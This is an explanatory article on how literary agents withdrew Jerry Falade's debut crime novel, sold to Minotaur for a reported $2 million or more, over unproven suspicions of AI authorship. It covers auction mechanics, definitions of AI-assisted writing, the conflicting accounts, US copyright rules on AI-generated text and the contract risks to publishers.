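# The collapse of Jerry Falade's book deal with Minotaur over suspected AI use

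## How a first novel is sold, and what counts as using AI

Jerry Falade is a Nigerian doctoral student in Texas. Fourteen editors bid for his debut crime novel, "Call Me, I'll Hide the Body". Minotaur Books, an imprint (a named publishing line) of Macmillan, won with a two-book offer that press reports put at more than $2 million. By the end of July 2026, the deal had collapsed over doubts about whether artificial intelligence (AI) had helped to write the novel, as the literary agent Erin Niumata recounts in *The $2.5 Million Question*. Falade denies that AI wrote any of it, and no public evidence settles how the novel was written. The dispute is easier to follow with some knowledge of how publishers buy first novels and how loosely people in the trade talk about "using AI".

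### From the manuscript to the auction

Large publishers buy most of their novels through literary agents. An agent represents the author and earns a commission only if a publisher buys the book. The commission is typically 15%, according to Writer's Digest's *How Book Advances Work*. The publisher pays the agent, who keeps the commission and passes the rest to the author.

The agent chooses which editors see the manuscript. Catherine Cho, a London agent who describes the process in Penguin's *How to get a book deal*, sends a book only to editors she expects to love it, and keeps second and third lists in case the first round fails. An editor who wants the book takes it to an acquisitions meeting, where colleagues from sales, marketing, publicity, production and finance estimate how many copies it might sell and how large an advance the publisher could offer.

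An advance is money that the publisher pays the author before publication and then recovers from the author's royalties, the percentage the author earns on each copy. Electric Literature's *An Agent Explains the Ins and Outs of Book Deals* uses the example of a $10,000 advance for a $25 book with a 10% royalty. The author earns $2.50 a copy, so the book has to sell 4,000 copies to earn back the advance, and many books never sell that many. The agent's stock answer to clients who ask how much they will get is "$5,000 to $50,000", and million-dollar advances are rare.

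When several editors want the same manuscript, the agent can hold an auction, in which their publishers bid against each other. Most books never reach one, as the publishing journalist Jane Friedman notes in *All About Auctions*. In a best-bid auction, each publisher names its highest offer and the agent compares them. In a round robin, publishers bid in rounds, which takes longer and, some agents believe, raises the price. A publisher may also try to prevent an auction with a pre-empt, a generous offer with a short deadline, meant to persuade the agent to take the book off the market. Authors need not accept the highest bid, and some prefer an editor who seems to understand the book.

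An auction measures how much other publishers want a book. Anthony Mattero, an agent on the panel that Friedman reported, regards several offers near the same figure as a very good sign of what the market will bear. Zachary Wagman of Flatiron, another Macmillan imprint, was more sceptical, and said that the market among publishers and a book's potential with the public "exist on different planets". This gap matters most for fiction, where the author often has no established public platform on which to base a price. Publishers have nevertheless paid large sums for unknown novelists before. Chad Harbach's "The Art of Fielding" sold for around $650,000 in 2009, according to the New Orleans radio station WWNO (2014).

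Auctions can also move very fast. Publishers Weekly's *Nancy Paulsen Books Buys YA Duology Thieves' Gambit in Six-House Auction* describes a submission that began on a Monday. One editor had expressed interest by early Wednesday, several publishers were asking to pre-empt by the end of the week, and a two-day auction ended in a seven-figure deal for three books. That schedule gives publishers enough time to read a manuscript and estimate its costs, but little time to ask how the author wrote it.

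### From an agreed deal to a signed contract

Up to this point no money has changed hands and either side can withdraw. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, explains in *Contracts* (2022) that a publisher may revoke or revise its offer at any time before the author accepts it, and that a counteroffer from the author cancels the original offer. An author who hasn't accepted an offer can likewise take the manuscript back.

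After an offer is accepted, the agent and editor usually record the main terms in a short deal memo. The form in the Authors Guild's *Deal Memo* has spaces for the advance and its instalments, the territory and languages, the delivery date, the royalties, and bonuses if the book becomes a best-seller or a film. Under general contract law, an exchange of emails can bind both sides. But American copyright law requires an exclusive licence to be in writing and signed by the person granting it, and nearly every book deal with a traditional publisher includes such a licence. So it may be unclear who is bound to what between the agreement of the deal and the signing of the contract.

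Publishers Weekly's *Can E-mails Be Binding in Publishing Deals* (2011) reports a case from that interval. An audiobook publisher settled terms with an agent by email, never obtained a signed contract, and produced the recording anyway. The agent disliked the recording and pressed the publisher to withdraw it. The publisher thought it had a deal, but took the audiobook off sale before any court could decide whether it did.

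The interval can last several months, because an agent has to vet the publisher's contract, the author and publisher have to sign it, and the first cheque has to arrive. Agreeing on the main terms does not commit the author to the rest of the publisher's standard contract, which the Authors Guild's *Negotiating a Book Contract* (2022) urges writers to negotiate clause by clause.

Once the contract is signed, the publisher owes the first instalment of the advance, and neither side can ordinarily cancel just because the other has broken a term, unless the contract allows it. But almost every contract calls for a "satisfactory" or "acceptable" manuscript, and if it leaves that judgement to the publisher's sole discretion, the publisher may reject even a competent book and ask for its money back. The author also gives warranties, which are promises that stated facts are true, including that the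 work is the author's own.

The Nelson Literary Agency says publishers usually pay an advance in thirds, with one part due on signing, one on delivery and acceptance of the manuscript, and one on publication. Larger advances are split into more parts, as many as six according to the Authors Guild (2021). A $2 million advance in four equal parts would bring $500,000 on signing, of which an agent on 15% would keep $75,000, and the rest would follow over a couple of years or more. If the book sells badly, the author keeps the advance, because the publisher carries that risk.

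The American contract often leaves out the rights to publish the book in other countries and languages and to film it. Agents try to hold these rights back and sell them separately, because the income then goes directly to the author instead of paying down the American advance. Each foreign publisher pays its own advance, and the commission rises to 20% or 25% because a second agent abroad takes a share. A heated auction helps sell these rights, and film and television interest can come before the book is finished. A British publisher quickly bought UK rights to "Thieves' Gambit" with a six-figure pre-empt, and translation sales followed in many territories. Although the contracts are separate, every buyer relies on the same manuscript, so doubt about its origin affects them all.

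### Why a first novel rests on trust

Publishers judge an established novelist partly on past sales. A first novelist has none, which can help at an auction because no disappointing figures hold the bidding down. But bidders who want to check whether a first novelist used AI have only the manuscript and the author's account of how it was written. If a novelist published books before the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people can compare the new one with those.

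Editors do try to get to know the author before buying a book. Wagman said he never buys one without a call with the author, and Cho describes meetings between the opening offers and the final bids. These conversations are mostly about the editor's plans for the book and whether the two people get on. Otherwise, the editor relies on the agent. Niumata describes her job as reading manuscripts, shaping them and putting her name behind them. Agents also sell to the same small circle of editors year after year, so an agent who misleads one can expect the next sale to be harder. A publisher that trusts a debut is therefore largely trusting the agent, who has little to go on besides the author's word.

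### What "using AI" can mean

Writers use AI in very different ways, and only some of these put a machine's sentences on the page.

Some writers use AI for research. Readers of Steven Rosenbaum's nonfiction book "The Future of Truth" found citations and quotations that chatbots had apparently invented, Northeastern Global News reported in *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026). Rosenbaum responded that the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude had played a part in the research, writing and editing. Writers also use AI to check spelling and grammar. Jane Friedman points out in *AI and Publishing* that Grammarly and Microsoft Word both have AI features, so a writer who accepts a corrected comma may be using AI without thinking about it. Niumata does not object to brainstorming with a chatbot, such as when a novelist talks through a plot hole with one as they might with a writing partner.

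Using AI for line editing, which means polishing a finished text sentence by sentence, affects the prose more directly. Mia Ballard, whose horror novel "Shy Girl" the publisher Hachette cancelled in March 2026, said that a friend editing the book had used AI without her knowledge. Rewriting with AI changes more of the text. One reader of Friedman's guide, who had self-published a 21,334-word book about recording achievements at work, was preparing to run each chapter through ChatGPT, telling it to shorten the text but keep the message. Drafting relies on AI the most. Elisa Shupe, a US Army veteran, self-published a novel written with extensive help from ChatGPT. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recognised Shupe as the author only of the selection and arrangement of the machine's text.

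The publishing trade distinguishes AI-assisted writing from AI-generated text. In AI-assisted writing, a person composed the sentences and used AI for something else, such as research or spelling. AI-generated text consists of sentences that a language model produced and that stayed in the work, whether or not somebody lightly revised them. Rosenbaum's research queries and Shupe's chapters are easy to classify this way, but line editing and rewriting are harder. A sentence is still the author's after a program swaps one adjective, but a program that rewrites a chapter to shorten it has composed new sentences, even if every idea in them is the author's.

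People who have to apply the labels draw the line in different places. Amazon's self-publishing service, KDP, classifies text by who or what first produced it. Under its *Content Guidelines*, text created by an AI tool remains AI-generated even after "substantial edits", while text that an author wrote and then used AI to edit, refine or improve is AI-assisted and need not be disclosed. By that test, the shortened chapters might well count as AI-assisted. Niumata will not represent a novel that somebody has run through a model "to punch up the prose". The Authors Guild, in *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, generally permits using AI for research and outlining but warns that a plot generated entirely by AI may breach the author's warranty. Friedman has not yet found labels that everyone accepts.

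Suppose two novelists each promise an agent "no AI". One has never opened a chatbot. The other spent a month trying out plot twists on one and asking it about police procedure, then wrote every sentence alone. Both may be honest. The second novelist could still put the Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark on the cover, because the scheme allows AI for research, brainstorming and outlining. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* expresses disappointment at that allowance. But a literal promise of "no AI" is almost impossible to keep. Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI Guidelines for Ghostwriting*, issued by a working group of professional ghostwriters in April 2026, says nobody can comply with "Do not use AI at all" because grammar checkers and web searches contain it. The guidelines ask writers to list each use instead. Without such a list, an agent who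 later learns about the second novelist's chatbot use cannot easily tell whether the novelist lied or the two of them understood "no AI" differently.

### How well models write fiction, and why publishers began to worry

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared writers trained in creative-writing programmes with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), experts preferred the human work when the models had only simple instructions, while many ordinary readers preferred the AI's. When the models were trained on an author's books, experts often preferred the AI's work too. AI stories fared worse in *SAGE* (2026), scoring 2.83 for literary quality, against 3.85 for pulp fiction and 4.02 for canonical works. *AI Fiction in the Wild*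 (2026) describes continuing trouble with coherence over long narratives.

Publishers had begun to worry by the spring of 2026, because agents were telling the Authors Guild about a growing number of plainly AI-generated submissions and readers had started to voice suspicions of AI use in public. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that such accusations are "incredibly difficult to prove" and will inevitably be made against authors who did not use AI.

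## What happened to "Call Me, I'll Hide the Body"

The hero of Falade's novel is a cleaner, a man criminals call when they need a body to disappear. He leaves Nigeria for Houston to study for a doctorate in chemistry, and a drug cartel draws him in because of his talent. Fandom Pulse's *The AI Witch Hunt Just Claimed a $2.4 Million Publishing Deal* attributes this plot summary to the entertainment trade site Deadline. Falade is himself a doctoral candidate in chemistry at Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). The novel remains unpublished, and several people who have commented on the dispute say they haven't read it.

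### From an unsolicited manuscript to fourteen bidders

Marc Gerald, an agent at Europa Content whose clients include the comedian Kevin Hart, received the manuscript unsolicited and took Falade on around the end of June 2026. He then met Falade in Dallas and sent the book to publishers and to people in film and television. *Scandale et soupçons d'IA* (Solym, 2026), a French account, cites The Wall Street Journal for these details.

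Minotaur, which won the fourteen-way auction, planned to publish the first of the two books in 2028. Sandy Hodgman of Hodgman Literary, who was selling the foreign rights alongside Gerald, reportedly had several six-figure offers from Britain.

Hollywood was interested too, and Jason Richman of the talent agency UTA was running an auction for the television rights. The entertainment journalist Jeff Sneider, who broke the story in The InSneider's *AI Scandal Rocks Publishing World*, compared the hero with Winston Wolf, the fixer Harvey Keitel plays in "Pulp Fiction", and thought the premise suited a television series with a new crime each week. Sneider had heard that Falade met dozens of producers and executives "over the past few months". Gerald had signed Falade only about a month earlier, so Falade may have been talking to producers before he had an agent, or Sneider's informants may have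 been speaking loosely.

If Gerald's dates are right, the book was on the market for a month at most.

### An editor's doubts

About halfway through the submissions, an editor raised concerns that Falade had used AI, Gerald told The Bookseller. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* repeats this account. None of the reports names the editor, and nobody has published the passages that caused the concern.

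It is also unclear how many other readers shared the suspicion. Andy Lewis, who writes a newsletter about books with screen potential, thought perhaps only one of the fourteen publishers had raised AI (Lewis, 2026, *IP Picks: 'John Wick' Meets 'Conclave' in a New Franchise Starter*). Sneider heard that several people in the trade had suspected AI early on, but that Minotaur and other bidders may have attributed whatever puzzled them to the author being from overseas. Neither Lewis nor Sneider names a witness.

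Europa Content questioned Falade and found his explanations clear and credible. According to UA.News' *Falade loses $2m deal over unverified manuscript provenance*, which summarises an article from Nation Kenya, the agency therefore decided against using an AI-text detector.

The reports disagree about when this first conversation took place. Solym writes that the agents questioned Falade after the editor raised concerns. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* reports that the agents vetted the book with him before the bidding began and went back to him after an editor asked questions. Hodgman later wrote only that the vetting happened "during the submission process", which fits either order. According to Fandom Pulse, Deadline also reported that the questions came up again while the team was negotiating film and television rights.

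The order of events matters to the publishers that were bidding. If the agents first asked Falade about AI because an editor had warned them, they kept offering the book after learning of a specific suspicion. It is unclear from the reports whether they told the other publishers.

### The meeting and the email of 29 July

On Wednesday 29 July the agency talked to Falade again. Gerald says that parts of Falade's story no longer matched what he had said before, and that the agency broke with him because it no longer had "total faith" in him. Gerald has not said publicly which parts changed.

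That evening Hodgman emailed publishers on Gerald's behalf, and Sneider published the email the same night with Falade's name removed. Hodgman praised an "incredible manuscript" that had "dazzled" the agents and leading publishers around the world, but said the agents were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion". They had vetted the book for AI use with Falade and trusted his assurance that he wrote it "without utilizing AI as a resource in the writing or editorial process". They could no longer substantiate that assurance, so they were withdrawing the book. Hodgman apologised to the agents' "publishing partners" and left the wider questions about authorship "for another day".

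In the email, Hodgman addressed what the agents were prepared to vouch for, without saying that AI had produced the novel, that Falade had lied, or why the agents had changed their minds. Gerald gave the reason later, in interviews. Gerald also kept calling the novel brilliant, however it was written, and told reporters that the agency felt "terrible for putting this into the universe".

Falade spoke to Sneider by phone that night. He called the accusations wrong and himself "completely innocent", and said that everything had happened within the past six hours. He said that somebody, possibly a disgruntled agent trying to save themselves, had started a rumour, and that his own agency had failed to stand by him. He would not name the agent he suspected. He offered the file's metadata as evidence, and asked whether the world's top publishers would have joined the auction if AI had really written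 the book. That last argument depends on how well editors can recognise AI prose. Gerald's account, in which the concern came from an editor who had read the manuscript, is also simpler than Falade's theory of a malicious agent.

### How the story became public

Sneider published within hours of the email but hid Falade's identity, calling him "Michael" and the book "Crime Novel". Falade had begged not to be identified because he was in America on a scholarship. Sneider phoned several friends for advice, including a New York Times journalist, and settled on a pseudonym as a compromise.

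Deadline followed with more details, and its reporter, Mike Fleming, named Falade but then removed the name, citing "a complicated set of reasons". The trade newsletter Publishers Lunch ran a report by Erin Somers, who quoted the agents' statement that they could no longer authenticate the book. Bransford (2026) listed Somers's report on 31 July in *$2.5 million book deal canceled over A.I. suspicions (This week in books)*. Publishers Lunch also reported that the commercial detector Pangram had given a 97% probability of AI use.

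The Bookseller published Falade's fullest statement on 31 July. He said that the story, characters, scenes, humour, structure and voice all came from him, and that he could show this with dated drafts, notes and messages. He also said he had lost American, British, translation and screen opportunities "without being given a proper chance to explain my writing process". By then or shortly afterwards, The Wall Street Journal had interviewed both Gerald and Falade. Within a week of Sneider's first article, the Journal, The Guardian and the New York Post had all named Falade.

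Gerald and Falade are these reports' main sources for almost everything that happened between the agency and the author. Much of the later coverage repeats what they told the first few reporters, so articles that agree on a detail may well rest on a single interview.

### Who ended what

Within days, a shorter version of the story appeared in which Minotaur cancelled the book. The OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its monitor of AI incidents, describes Minotaur cancelling a contract after detection tools raised suspicions. It also misspells Falade's name. Fandom Pulse also opens by reporting that Minotaur had pulled the novel, but its next paragraph describes Hodgman withdrawing it.

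The agents withdrew the book from the foreign publishers who were considering it and stopped representing Falade, according to the email and reports by Bransford, Solym and Plagiarism Today.

The fate of the American deal is less certain. Sneider reported on the night of 29 July that it was "likely to be canceled". Two days later Lewis wrote that it was off, and Bransford, relaying Publishers Lunch, said the agents had scuppered it. But Falade had told Sneider on the night of 29 July that his publisher was still willing to hear his side. If he was right, Minotaur had not yet decided when the agents sent their email.

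Minotaur and Macmillan have made no known public statement. KERA asked Minotaur for comment but had received no reply when it published its story on 13 August. Minotaur may have formally cancelled the deal, or it may have let an unfinished deal lapse once the agents would no longer vouch for the book. The agents could stop selling the novel, but they did not own it. Falade could still offer it to Minotaur or anyone else unless he had already signed the rights away.

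Several commentators have drawn conclusions from the agents' decision to act first. At the usual 15%, their commission would have been $300,000 on $2 million or $600,000 on $4 million, before any foreign or screen sales. Plagiarism Today doubts that an agent would give up that much without serious reservations. In the Substack discussion *An author's $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use*, the novelist Lincoln Michel assumed that the decision had some basis but declined to judge an author whose work he had not read.

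The lost commission is fair evidence that the agents took their doubts seriously, but much weaker evidence that they were right. Agents could rationally give up one commission to protect their standing with editors and earn later ones. Kathleen Schmidt, a book publicist who took part in the same discussion, thought the agents clearly had their reasons, but that many of their public statements looked like face-saving. She was also uncomfortable with how openly they had talked about a client.

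### Where the accounts conflict

The agents and Falade disagree about what passed between them, and about what AI had to do with the book.

| Question | The agents' account | Falade's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone ask him about AI? | Yes, during the submissions and again on 29 July | No one asked him anything, and he never had a proper chance to explain |
| Did his answers change? | Yes, though Gerald has not said how | He rejects the accusations as a whole |
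| Did the agents use a detector? | No | He feared that somebody had used a faulty one, and he had not consented to it |
| Did he use AI? | He assured them that he had not, and they can no longer substantiate this | For research, but not to write or revise the book |

Reporters differ over the size of the deal. The Guardian put Minotaur's offer at more than $2 million, Deadline at $2.4 million and Publishers Lunch at $2.5 million. These could easily be the same offer, rounded differently. Sneider heard at least $2.5 million and possibly as much as $4 million. Nobody has explained his upper figure. Best-seller or film bonuses might account for some of the gap, but that is a guess. Falade would not discuss figures.

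Sneider wrote that Falade had "inked" the deal and would have to return the money to Minotaur, which implies a signed contract and a first payment. Falade told Sneider that he had "signed a life-changing contract". Plagiarism Today treats the deal as signed and repeats Sneider's point about repayment. Solym found nothing in the available reports to show whether the parties had signed final agreements, and wrote instead of interrupted negotiations.

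The dates support Solym's caution. Gerald had represented Falade for only about a month, and it can take several months just to get from an accepted offer to the first cheque. Falade and Sneider may have said "signed" when Falade had only accepted an offer. A very quick contract is also possible, and a copy of it or a bank record would settle the question.

It is unclear whether Falade's agents ever asked him about AI. He complained to Sneider that "no one asked me anything" within hours of losing his agents and straight after a remark about rumours, so he may have meant that nobody had asked for his side before acting on the rumours. His later statement to The Bookseller is consistent with his having had a conversation that he thought inadequate. But Plagiarism Today reports his position as a flat denial that anyone had ever asked him about AI. That denial would be false if the agents questioned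 him even once. Messages between Falade and the agency from July would probably show who was right, but neither side is known to have published any.

Gerald told The Bookseller that Falade had given conflicting answers about his use of AI. This is the most important claim in the agents' case because it is the only reason they have given for changing their minds. Outsiders cannot check it, since nobody has released either set of answers. A person with something to hide might well contradict himself when questioned a second time, but so might an honest person who had written a book over a long period and was asked more detailed questions at the second meeting. Without the wording of both conversations, the report that his answers changed does little to show which explanation is right.

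Falade told The Bookseller he was worried that somebody had put his novel through faulty AI-detection software. He told Sneider that he distrusted such programs because they had labelled manuscripts of his from as far back as 2017 as AI-generated. Gerald denies that the agency used a detector. Publishers Lunch reported a result from one, Pangram, and Schmidt says the newsletter ran the test itself on a manuscript she thinks it should not have had. If she is right, Gerald's denial and Falade's fear are both justified, because a trade newsletter rather than his agents put the novel through a detector without his consent.

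The date of that test is not public. In Gerald's account, the test played no part in the agents' decision, which they based on what Falade told them. The agents' statements therefore conflict with the OECD summary, which reports that detection tools triggered the cancellation.

### Research with AI, and what Falade had promised

Falade told The Wall Street Journal that he had used AI to research elements of the book, but not to write it. This may contradict the assurance in Hodgman's email, depending on whether "the writing or editorial process" includes research and on exactly what Falade said.

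Falade's admission and his assurance are both true if writing and editing are read narrowly as composing and revising sentences, because research is neither. The trade makes a similar distinction between AI-assisted writing and AI-generated text. The narrow reading also fits Falade's denial, since Solym reports that he disputes using AI to write or revise the book.

On a broad reading, writing a novel includes researching it. Hodgman's wording gives this reading some support, because the assurance covers AI "as a resource", and a research tool is a resource. An agent who understood the assurance this way would have good reason to feel misled by the use of a chatbot for research, even if Falade wrote every sentence of the novel.

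However, the wording comes from the agents, who were summarising an earlier conversation in an email explaining why they had stopped relying on it. Falade's own words are not public. He may have said "I didn't use AI to write it", which wouldn't rule out using it for research, or "I didn't use AI", which most people would take to cover research too. If the agents never asked him, as he reportedly maintains, he gave them no assurance that the admission could contradict.

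His admission might be the change that Gerald noticed. Suppose that Falade said in the first conversation that he had not used AI, thinking only of the prose, and then mentioned his research when the agents pressed him on 29 July. Gerald would have heard a new story when Falade thought he was only adding a detail, which would explain why both sound so sure. But Gerald may have been referring to something else, such as the dates of drafts or the way Falade revised them. The reports do not say when Falade first mentioned research.

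Agents also had no common rule on AI that Falade could have relied on. Anna Silman surveyed the trade for The Wall Street Journal in mid-August, in an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos*. Some agents told authors they would not represent anyone who used AI at all, even for research. Others did not ask and hoped the subject would not come up. Emma Dries, an agent at Triangle House Literary, had recently turned down a nonfiction writer whose work excited her after the writer admitted to often using AI for inspiration. That writer already had several other offers of representation, so an admission that leads one agency to reject a writer may not matter to another.

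Falade has admitted using AI for something, so it is inaccurate to say without qualification that he did not use it. His admission does not establish that a language model wrote any of the novel's sentences, so the central dispute remains unresolved. The reports do not identify the program he used or describe what he asked it. A list of his queries would show whether he used it only for research.

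### Falade's position since August

Plagiarism Today reported on 5 August that Falade had hired a lawyer and said he would keep trying to publish the novel. He also sent several news organisations a statement blaming racial bias. On Instagram, he posted extracts from texts and emails about the book that he said were from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

"I'll talk when the time is right," Falade wrote in another post, which KERA quoted on 13 August, adding that he was "definitely innocent". He did not reply to KERA's questions, and neither did Gerald. SMU told the station that the novel had nothing to do with his work at the university and declined to say more. Falade did talk to Silman for the Journal's mid-August article. He again denied the accusations and said he had been unable to sleep or eat well.

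The autumn coverage mostly retold the events of July. On 24 October, UA.News summarised the Nation Kenya article, repeating its account of the agents' trust and change of mind but dating the withdrawal email to August. On 16 November, SmarterArticles again presented Falade's drafts, notes and messages as his defence, and noted that there had been no tribunal and no finding of fact.

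## Why doubt alone could end the deal

Nobody had shown that AI wrote any of Falade's novel when the sale fell through. A Macmillan spokesperson gave no opinion on that question, saying only that the publisher had taken part in the auction and that the agent eventually withdrew the book, according to Reporter.gr's *Συγγραφέας κινδυνεύει να χάσει συμφωνία $2 εκατ. λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek article that draws on The Wall Street Journal. Copyright law and the usual terms of a book contract help explain why an unconfirmed doubt could stop a sale of this size.

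### What the publisher pays for

A publisher usually buys an exclusive licence to a novel rather than the copyright, so it alone can publish the book in the agreed formats and countries. Reporter.gr writes that Minotaur bid for the American rights and that HarperCollins had acquired the British ones. If somebody else prints the book, the publisher can sue to stop them. Without that power a large advance would make little sense, because a rival could sell the same text without paying the author. Film Stories, in *The book deal*, recalls that the distributor of the horror film "Night of the Living Dead" left off the copyright notice that American law then required, so anyone could sell copies, and many companies did.

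Copyright begins automatically when a person writes an original text. Registering it with the US Copyright Office is voluntary, but American owners need a registration before they can enforce their rights in court.

### How AI-generated text weakens that right

American copyright covers only what a human created. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) compares a prompt to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the program chooses the rhymes, structure and words, so the user is not the author and nobody owns the poem. Applicants who register a work containing such text must describe what the human contributed and exclude the rest, unless the AI's share is trivial. According to National Law Review's *OUTPUT v. INPUT*, they generally have to exclude an AI-generated passage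 if copyright would protect it had a person written it. They don't have to mention spell-checking or brainstorming.

The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) discusses mixed works in more detail. An author who uses AI to brainstorm or outline, and then writes the text, keeps the full copyright in it. Prompts alone do not make the user an author, even after many revisions, because each new prompt produces another chance result and copyright does not reward effort. But authors who feed their own writing into a model, for example to put a first-person story into the third person, keep the rights in whatever remains perceptible in the output. By the same reasoning, the self-publisher who planned to have ChatGPT shorten each chapter would keep the rights in the wording that survived. Authors can also claim their own revisions of a model's text, if these are original enough,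 and a creative arrangement of its passages.

The courts have settled only the extreme case, in which a program is named as the sole author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture and listed a program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that an author must be human. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court did not consider this because he had given up the argument at the Copyright Office. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal (Reuters, *US Supreme Court declines to hear dispute over copyrights for AI-generated material*, 2026). It gave no comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves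 the ruling in force but does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees with it.

Two pending lawsuits concern works people made with AI's help. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney, and it won first place at the Colorado State Fair, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because he would not exclude the generated material, but said he could register his own edits. Myers (2026) reports in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* that the case was still undecided in late November 2026 and that both sides had asked the judge to rule without a trial. In the other case, Ankit Sahni gave an app a photograph he had taken and a second image to supply the style. His company sued in May 2026 after the Office refused to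 register the result.

Both cases are about pictures. By mid-August no federal court had set a different rule for prose, according to the National Law Review. So it is still unclear how much a novelist must revise a model's paragraph to own it. Jane Friedman told KERA that nobody will know where the line is until courts examine such cases.

### A novel with some AI passages keeps most of its protection

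Plagiarism Today warns that a publisher could in theory have paid millions for a book that anyone was free to copy, though it calls this an extreme example. That could happen only if a model had written almost all of the novel. SmarterArticles also goes too far in suggesting that an exclusive right may be worth nothing if no one knows which parts of the book it fails to cover.

If a model wrote 9,000 words of a 90,000-word novel, a pirate who reprinted the whole book would still be copying 81,000 words by the author, and the publisher could sue. The pirate could safely sell only the model's 9,000 words, which few readers would want on their own. The Copyright Office handles such mixed works routinely. Its head, Shira Perlmutter, told senators in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026) that it had registered more than 7,000 claims in which applicants had excluded AI-generated material, and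 that it planned further guidance on these exclusions later in the year.

Copyright protection shrinks as a model writes more of the book. An author who let a model write nearly everything might hold copyright only in the selection and arrangement of the text, as Elisa Shupe did. Lawyers call this protection "thin" because a competitor could freely reuse the individual passages.

If a publisher suspects AI-generated text but cannot tell which passages a model wrote, it does not know what to exclude when it registers the book. If it claims the whole text and turns out to be wrong, the Copyright Office may cancel the registration. A court may also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. Wilful blindness counts as knowledge, so a pirate's lawyers would ask what the publisher did after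 an editor raised suspicions. Applicants who are unsure how to fill in the form may state generally that a work contains AI-generated material and let the Office follow up, but a publisher can hardly do that when the novelist denies using AI.

The AI research Falade admits to would not affect the book's copyright. According to Reporter.gr, he ran an open-source model on his own device and asked, for example, which chemical could dissolve a human body and what the most American word for "wardrobe" was. Copyright does not protect facts or single words, whether a person or an AI supplies them.

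### How the contract raises the stakes

Falade's contract with Minotaur, if the two signed one, is not public. In most book contracts, the author warrants that they are the sole author, that the work is original and that it infringes nobody's rights. Some publishers now add an explicit promise about AI.

A warranty can matter more than copyright. The 90,000-word novel's author still owns nine-tenths of the text, but has broken any promise to have written all of it. Depending on the wording, that breach may allow the publisher to end the whole contract. An author who promised only that the work was "original" has a better defence, because publishers have traditionally used that word to rule out plagiarism, and AI-generated sentences don't necessarily copy anyone else's.

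The contract usually backs the warranties with an indemnity, a promise to cover the publisher's losses and legal costs if a warranty proves false. A publisher that had to pulp finished copies could bill the author. But the indemnity is worth only what the author can pay, and a doctoral student who had already spent much of a $2.4 million advance could not repay it. A careful publisher therefore tries to settle its doubts before paying the advance.

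The publisher must also act in good faith when it rejects a manuscript as unsatisfactory. In 1982 a federal court in New York allowed Senator Barry Goldwater to keep the advance for his memoirs because the publisher had rejected the manuscript without offering him editorial help. A publisher might also lose in court if it rejected a novel over suspected AI use but claimed the problem was style. After a valid rejection, many contracts let the author repay the advance from the proceeds of selling the book elsewhere, but that helps little if the same suspicion puts off other publishers.

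Film buyers also ask for proof of ownership in the form of a "chain of title", the documents that trace the film rights from the author to the producer. These typically include the author's warranties, the agreement that transfers the rights, and a release confirming that the publisher does not hold them. Distributors also expect the producer to have insurance against claims that the film infringes someone's rights, and the insurer asks for much the same documents. A production can cost many times what the book did, so doubt about the first document in the chain can put far more money at risk than the price of the rights. Film Stories reports that Falade's former agency is no longer offering the film rights.

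Copyright does not protect ideas, so a film buyer could not own the novel's premise, and any studio may make a series about a chemist who disposes of bodies for criminals. A buyer would be paying for Falade's particular characters, scenes and dialogue, and its rights to those would be weaker if AI had generated the text.

### When a publisher is better off withdrawing

An invented example shows how much doubt a publisher can afford. Suppose that Minotaur would make $1 million from the novel if it was sound. If it was tainted, meaning that AI-generated text came to light and made the book unsaleable, the publisher would lose the whole $2.4 million advance. Walking away costs nothing. Call the chance of taint *p*. The publisher breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

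(1 − *p*) × $1 million = *p* × $2.4 million

This gives *p* = 1 ÷ 3.4, or about 29%. A publisher that put the chance of taint at 35% would expect to lose $190,000 by going ahead, even though it thought the author was probably honest.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Gain if sound | Loss if tainted | Break-even chance of taint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1 million | $2.4 million | 29% |
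| Recalling the book costs another $600,000 | $1 million | $3 million | 25% |
| The novel becomes a best-seller | $3 million | $2.4 million | 56% |
| The truth comes out after the publisher has paid a quarter of the advance | $1 million | $600,000 | 63% |

Copyright problems alone would rarely cause a $2.4 million loss, because a novel with a few AI-written passages keeps most of its protection. The example also depends on readers, booksellers or film buyers turning against the book. It does not apply to a case in which the author used a chatbot to look up chemicals.

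The last row of the table also shows why a publisher might prefer to wait. Minotaur planned to publish in 2028, so it had well over a year to examine drafts and question the author. If it had not yet signed or paid, it had little to lose by investigating. The calculation explains why a publisher might drop a book without proof, but not why anyone had to do so within a day. There is also no sign that Minotaur made such a calculation before the agents acted.

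### What the agents gave up

Europa Content would have earned a commission of $360,000 on $2.4 million, and more from British and screen sales. Dropping a client so publicly may also have hurt the agents' reputation with other writers. Plagiarism Today compares an agent to a lawyer, with an obligation to protect the client's interests, and a novelist choosing an agent might well remember how quickly Europa dropped Falade.

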